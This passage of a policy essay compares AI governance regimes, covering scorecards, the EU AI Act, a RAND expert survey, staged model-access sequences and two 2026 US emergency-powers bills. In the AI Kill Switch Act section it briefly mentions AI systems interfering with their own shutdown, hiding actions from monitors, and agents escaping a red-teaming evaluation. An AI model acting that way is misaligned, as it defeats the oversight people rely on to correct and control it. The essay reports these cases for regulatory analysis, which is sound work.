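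By default, each category counts for 20% of the total, and the criteria within a category share its weight equally, so a criterion counts for more in a category with fewer criteria. Enforceability is one of six criteria in its category and counts for 3.3% of the total, while privacy is one of four in another and counts for 5%. Raising a country from 1 to 5 on enforceability would add 0.13 to its overall score, while the same improvement in privacy would add 0.2. In the worked example, by contrast, the enforcement rate determines whether the allowlist comes first or last.

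Prabhakar and colleagues include sensible safeguards against choosing weights to get a preferred answer. Evaluators who want different weights must declare and justify them before scoring, and must also report the result with the default weights. They should not conclude much from a small difference between two countries until they have tested other weights and checked how well independent evaluators agree. The framework has not yet been tested this way on complete national portfolios, and it rates policies as written, so even a high score would not mean that a regime stops misusers.

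Scorecards can include rights, fairness and the concentration of power, which are hard to express in points of benefit and harm. But they handle the denial window badly because they add scores together. If a substitute were available on the first day, the allowlist would prevent no harm, and running it would still subtract 2 points. On the scorecard above, it would still score 90 for stopping misuse, and adding a third criterion for timing would only dilute that score. An analyst who uses a scorecard should therefore first check whether a substitute already exists, and score the regimes only if none does.

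## Using a comparison to choose a policy

In the worked example, open release remained a viable option only because the licensing authority kept running after a substitute had arrived. If an expiry clause closes the authority when the substitute arrives, licensing beats open release in all four scenarios. Anyone who accepts the example's numbers can then rule out open release without deciding how likely each scenario is. Officials should look for results like this first, because people who disagree about the future can still agree on them.

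The choice among the remaining options depends mostly on how much harm misusers would cause, which nobody can observe in advance. Enforcement is easier to check once a regime is running. With high harm and no substitute, the allowlist had to turn away at least 58% of misusers at the start to beat licensing. A government could estimate the refusal rate by having investigators send the provider 50 false applications like those a criminal might make. If the provider refuses fewer than 29, the list is probably not strict enough to justify what honest users lose. With 50 applications, the estimate could be off by about 14 percentage points either way, so 27 refusals would be a reason to test again, while 15 would be a reason to switch to licensing.

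The official should publish the threshold and the planned response before the test. Otherwise the agency that runs the list can explain away a bad result.

### The European Commission's options for the AI Act

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) accompanied its proposal for the AI Act and compared five options:

- **Option 1:** a voluntary labelling scheme.
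- **Option 2:** separate rules for individual sectors.
- **Option 3:** mandatory requirements for high-risk AI applications.
- **Option 3+:** the same requirements, plus voluntary codes of conduct for other applications.
- **Option 4:** mandatory requirements for all AI applications.

The law had four objectives: safe AI that respects fundamental rights, legal certainty for investors, better enforcement of existing law, and a single European market. The Commission chose Option 3+ because it considered the safeguards proportionate to the risks and the costs as low as possible.

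The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated that compliance would cost €100 million to €500 million in total by 2025, or up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI. Verification could add another 2–5%. At the top of both ranges, a company investing €1 million in a high-risk application would spend €100,000 on compliance and verification. Companies with no high-risk applications would pay nothing unless they chose to follow a voluntary code. Each member state would need between one and 25 full-time staff.

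Options 3 and 4 are easy to compare because they differ mainly in how much AI they cover. The Commission expected 5–15% of applications to be high-risk, so Option 4 would have covered roughly seven to 20 times as many as Option 3. Option 3+ was almost certain to beat Option 3, since it only added voluntary codes. But the summary describes the benefits without quantifying them, so a reader cannot work out how much harm the law would have to prevent to be worth its cost. Citizens and civil society groups were more likely than industry to object to limiting the mandatory rules to high-risk uses, and a cost estimate could not settle that disagreement.

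All five options concerned AI applications. General-purpose models became prominent while the EU was still negotiating, and the final 2024 law added separate duties for their developers. However, LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the law's definition of a serious incident was designed for AI systems, so these developers might not have to report an incident that caused no physical damage. The Commission's guidelines also count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents.

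Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review, and added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. The cost estimate for 2025 therefore covered a year when companies did not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements. The Commission had planned to review the framework five years after it began to apply, but the two largest changes came sooner, so a policy needs reviews prompted by events as well as reviews on fixed dates.

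### RAND's survey of experts

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, RAND, March 2026) compares policies using a Delphi study, in which the same panel answers questions several times so that participants can reconsider their answers. In January and February 2025, 24 American experts in AI technology and policy rated 11 categories of legal and policy measures over three rounds.

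The panel was not optimistic about most of the measures, and it grew more sceptical about their feasibility over the rounds. It found incentives to find and disclose risks and voluntary safety standards the most promising, and mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors the least. The experts also thought comprehensive federal measures unlikely within five to ten years, so Romanosky and colleagues suggest concentrating on steps that do not need the federal government, such as legal protection for researchers who look for flaws.

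These results depend on each policy's chance of adoption as well as its effect, though they are easy to misread as a ranking by effect alone. Suppose a mandatory standard would prevent 60% of some harm but has a 10% chance of becoming law, while a voluntary one would prevent 8% and has a 90% chance of adoption. The expected reductions are 6% and 7.2%, so an outside group deciding where to spend its time might prefer the voluntary standard. But a legislator with the deciding vote on the mandatory standard should not rate it lower just because experts doubt it will pass.

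The survey also predates the events of 2026. About 16 months after the final round, the Commerce Department restricted access to two Anthropic models with a single letter. This showed that restrictions on particular actors had become feasible, at least for a few weeks, but not that they reduce the risk of catastrophe. The panel's doubts about comprehensive legislation have proved more accurate so far, and the voluntary accord of September 2026 resembles one of the measures it rated highest. An analyst could use such ratings to estimate the chance that a law passes, but not the rate at which it would be enforced.

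### Combining regimes in a sequence

A government can change regimes over time. An allowlist is most useful in the first weeks, when defenders need a head start, and a review can find faults in a model's safeguards before general release. Neither helps much once anyone can download a substitute.

The steps have to come in a workable order. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises an OpenAI policy blueprint for listing obligations without saying what must be in place first. An allowlist that opens on launch day likewise needs trained reviewers and an application process beforehand.

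One possible sequence for a hosted model with dangerous cyber skills, using invented dates, would be:

| Stage | Who has access | When the stage ends |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist, from 1 February 2027 | Producers of widely used software, then other vetted defenders | The safeguards pass a review, or on 2 May 2027 |
| General release | Everyone gets the version with strong safeguards; only vetted defenders get the version with fewer | A substitute appears, or on 31 July 2027 |
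| After expiry | The developer decides | No end date |

If the review found a serious fault that the developer had not fixed by 2 May, the government could ask a court for more time. The first stage would also end if a substitute appeared. Buyers in countries under an arms embargo could stay excluded during both stages, which would add an export tier to the sequence.

The trigger has to be precise enough that officials cannot argue about it afterwards. A model could count as a substitute if anyone can download it, or use it without vetting, and it scores within five percentage points of the restricted model on an agreed test of turning software flaws into working attacks. GLM-5.2, for example, would not have ended a restriction on Mythos Preview, because it scored less than half as high on ExploitBench. A testing centre such as CAISI could have 14 days to test each new candidate. Some of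 the tasks should be secret, because otherwise a developer could train a model to do well on the test and end a competitor's restriction.

The five-point margin is a judgement. A wider margin would end restrictions sooner, which might be better if weaker models can already do most of the damage, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox suggest.

The expiry date is a safeguard in case the trigger fails because the testing centre is slow or nobody tests the right model. In this sequence it comes after 180 days, the middle of the four-to-eight-month range for the lag, but that may still be too early. With the numbers from the worked example, ending an allowlist six months before a substitute arrives would give up 55 points if harm is high and save 17 if it is low, before running costs. A government with evidence of a longer lag for one capability should choose a later date at the start, before it has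 a restriction to defend.

### Keeping options open

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and spend generously on the ability to regulate well later. The argument rests on four assumptions. Within ten years, AI might transform society as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them. A technology with major military uses will need some government oversight. And building the necessary institutions takes years, so governments cannot wait until the systems exist.

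Winter and Bullock recommend reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, and secure channels for governments to share information. They expect these to cost taxpayers money but hardly burden developers. They oppose an immediate licensing regime like drug approval, partly because governments have been bad at predicting technology. For example, Congress regulated home taping in the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, and the personal computer soon made most of the law obsolete. They also warn that a regulatory regime is hard to change once adopted.

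The worked example can show what better information is worth. Suppose high and low harm are equally likely, no substitute becomes available, and each regime costs money only while it operates.

| Approach | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Choose licensing for the year, without knowing the level of harm | 46 |
| Know the level of harm from the start | 57 |
| Leave access open for three months while finding out | 43 |
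| Use licensing for three months while finding out | 54 |
| Use an allowlist for three months while finding out | 52 |

In the last four rows, the government chooses licensing if harm turns out to be low and an allowlist if it is high. Knowing the level of harm from the start is worth 11 points, which supports Winter and Bullock's argument for building expertise early. But waiting three months with open access does worse than choosing licensing without the information, so the example gives less support to leaving access unrestricted while waiting for it.

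Starting with licensing scores slightly better than starting with an allowlist, but the table leaves out the difficulty of switching. Moving from licensing to an allowlist means taking the model away from people who already use it, and misusers would keep whatever they had produced. A government that wants to be able to change policy later may therefore prefer to start with the allowlist and loosen it.

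### When temporary powers last

The main danger of a temporary restriction is that it becomes permanent. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ends a national emergency after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and presidents kept renewing it for more than 45 years. Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but the president can veto it. Proposals such as the US Congress' *National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025* (2025) would add requirements for declaring and renewing emergencies.

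An expiry date is therefore a weak limit if the official who imposed the restriction can also renew it. In the sequence above, any extension past 31 July should require new evidence and the approval of a court or Congress.

In *Locked Down*, Leicht sees a broader shift in control over American AI policy, from technology entrepreneurs to intelligence agencies. That shift can outlast any single order. For example, the Commerce Department withdrew its export controls on Anthropic in June, but the company's commitment to cooperate on future standards and releases may have survived. An expiry clause should end both the restriction and any promises officials obtained in return for lifting it.

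This objection applies to Winter and Bullock's plan too, since an agency with more information and broader powers can misuse them. But an unprepared government may act more harshly, as the June letter suggests. Reporting requirements carry less risk of misuse than standby powers to shut down a model, so a legislature could pass the first without the second.

### What the scores cannot settle

An analyst should check whether a regime is legal before scoring it, because a regime that a court strikes down prevents no misuse. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider model weights themselves unlikely to have First Amendment protection, but they argue that restricting open release, or access through an API, would be a prior restraint. If they are right, even a government-mandated allowlist for a hosted model could face a constitutional challenge. A developer's voluntary allowlist would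 not, because the First Amendment restrains only the government.

De Mooy distinguishes a governance process from discretion. A process has published thresholds, fixed time limits, results that outsiders can understand, and someone accountable for them. Discretion depends on relationships and often on politics. Two regimes with the same enforcement rate and costs would get the same score under the formula, even if one followed such a process and the other relied on discretion. Somebody has to decide how much extra misuse, if any, to accept in exchange for an appeal or a published rule.

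Publishing criteria and allowing appeals may weaken the controls only slightly. Officials could publish who qualifies for an allowlist while keeping secret the checks that catch false applications. They need not restore a company's access while its appeal is pending, and a successful appeal recovers benefits that would otherwise be lost. The hardest case is an emergency, when officials may have to act before they can explain their decision publicly.

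### Two bills on emergency powers

Members of the House introduced two bipartisan bills on 23 July 2026 that would give the government emergency powers over AI models. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan sponsored the FRONTIER Act, and Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The table draws on the text of the AI Kill Switch Act and on Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's time limits come from PolicyRisk's summary, *HR9925*.

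| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can order a restriction? | The Secretary of Commerce | The Secretary of Homeland Security |
| On what ground? | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | A "covered incident", such as an AI system interfering with its own shutdown |
| For how long? | About 45 days for a provisional order; generally up to 90 for a final one, renewable | No limit stated |
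| How can the developer appeal? | An expedited hearing where the Secretary must justify the order, then the courts | A request to the Secretary within 48 hours, or a federal appeals court within 60 days |
| What does Congress receive? | Every order, and a report twice a year | A report on the incident behind each order |
| What is the maximum civil penalty for defying an order? | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day |

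The FRONTIER Act has better protection against abuse because it puts the burden of proof on the government and its orders lapse. It would also be the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But a future official might still use export law by giving a different reason, such as diversion to foreign military intelligence, the reason given in the June 2026 letter. The time limit alone would not have helped Anthropic, since the June controls ended after 18 days, but an early hearing might have.

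The trigger in the US House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) is vague. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, which leaves a lot to the Secretary's judgment. Its threshold of 10^26 operations is more exact, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Including this later training partly answers the criticism that compute thresholds miss reasoning models. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, wants the government to have milder powers it could use before a catastrophe is imminent.

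Outside emergencies, the government would license the independent organisations that check developers instead of licensing each model, and it could revoke an organisation's licence if its work proved poor.

The AI Kill Switch Act is more specific about what counts as an emergency. Its triggers include interference with a shutdown, an AI system hiding its actions from monitors, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The bypass of Fable 5's safeguards reported in June probably would not have qualified, because a person had asked for the output and nobody reported harm on that scale. The bill therefore deals mainly with loss of control and is less useful against people who misuse a model.

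Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that even the Hugging Face attack might have fallen outside the emergency powers, because it happened during an evaluation and the bill exempts structured testing. The bill defines one kind of testing, red-teaming, as taking place in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exemption ended when the agents escaped. With a clearer definition, the government would not have to argue this during an attack.

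Developers would have to be able to cut off individual users as well as shut down the whole model. The Secretary would have to consider requiring intermediate steps, such as disabling one capability, and any order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The duties would initially apply only to companies that offer a large model through a hosted service or similar channel and earn at least $500 million a year from it, which would leave out many developers of open-weight models. The Secretary would update these definitions every year.

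The appeal process is weaker than the FRONTIER Act's. A developer's request for reconsideration does not suspend the order, and the request is denied if the Secretary does not answer within five days. Since the order has no expiry date, a developer that loses must comply until the Secretary or a court lifts it. Limiting the order to 45 days and requiring the Secretary to prove the need for any renewal would fix much of this while still allowing a fast shutdown.

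In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the FRONTIER Act still in committee, with no recorded action since its referral on 23 July. Senator Maria Cantwell published a framework on 7 October that would require independent audits before release, which is closer to licensing than either House bill. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reported that senators had left for the election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package. The administration had also repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

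By December 2026 the bills had only weeks left to pass. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed both chambers by then.
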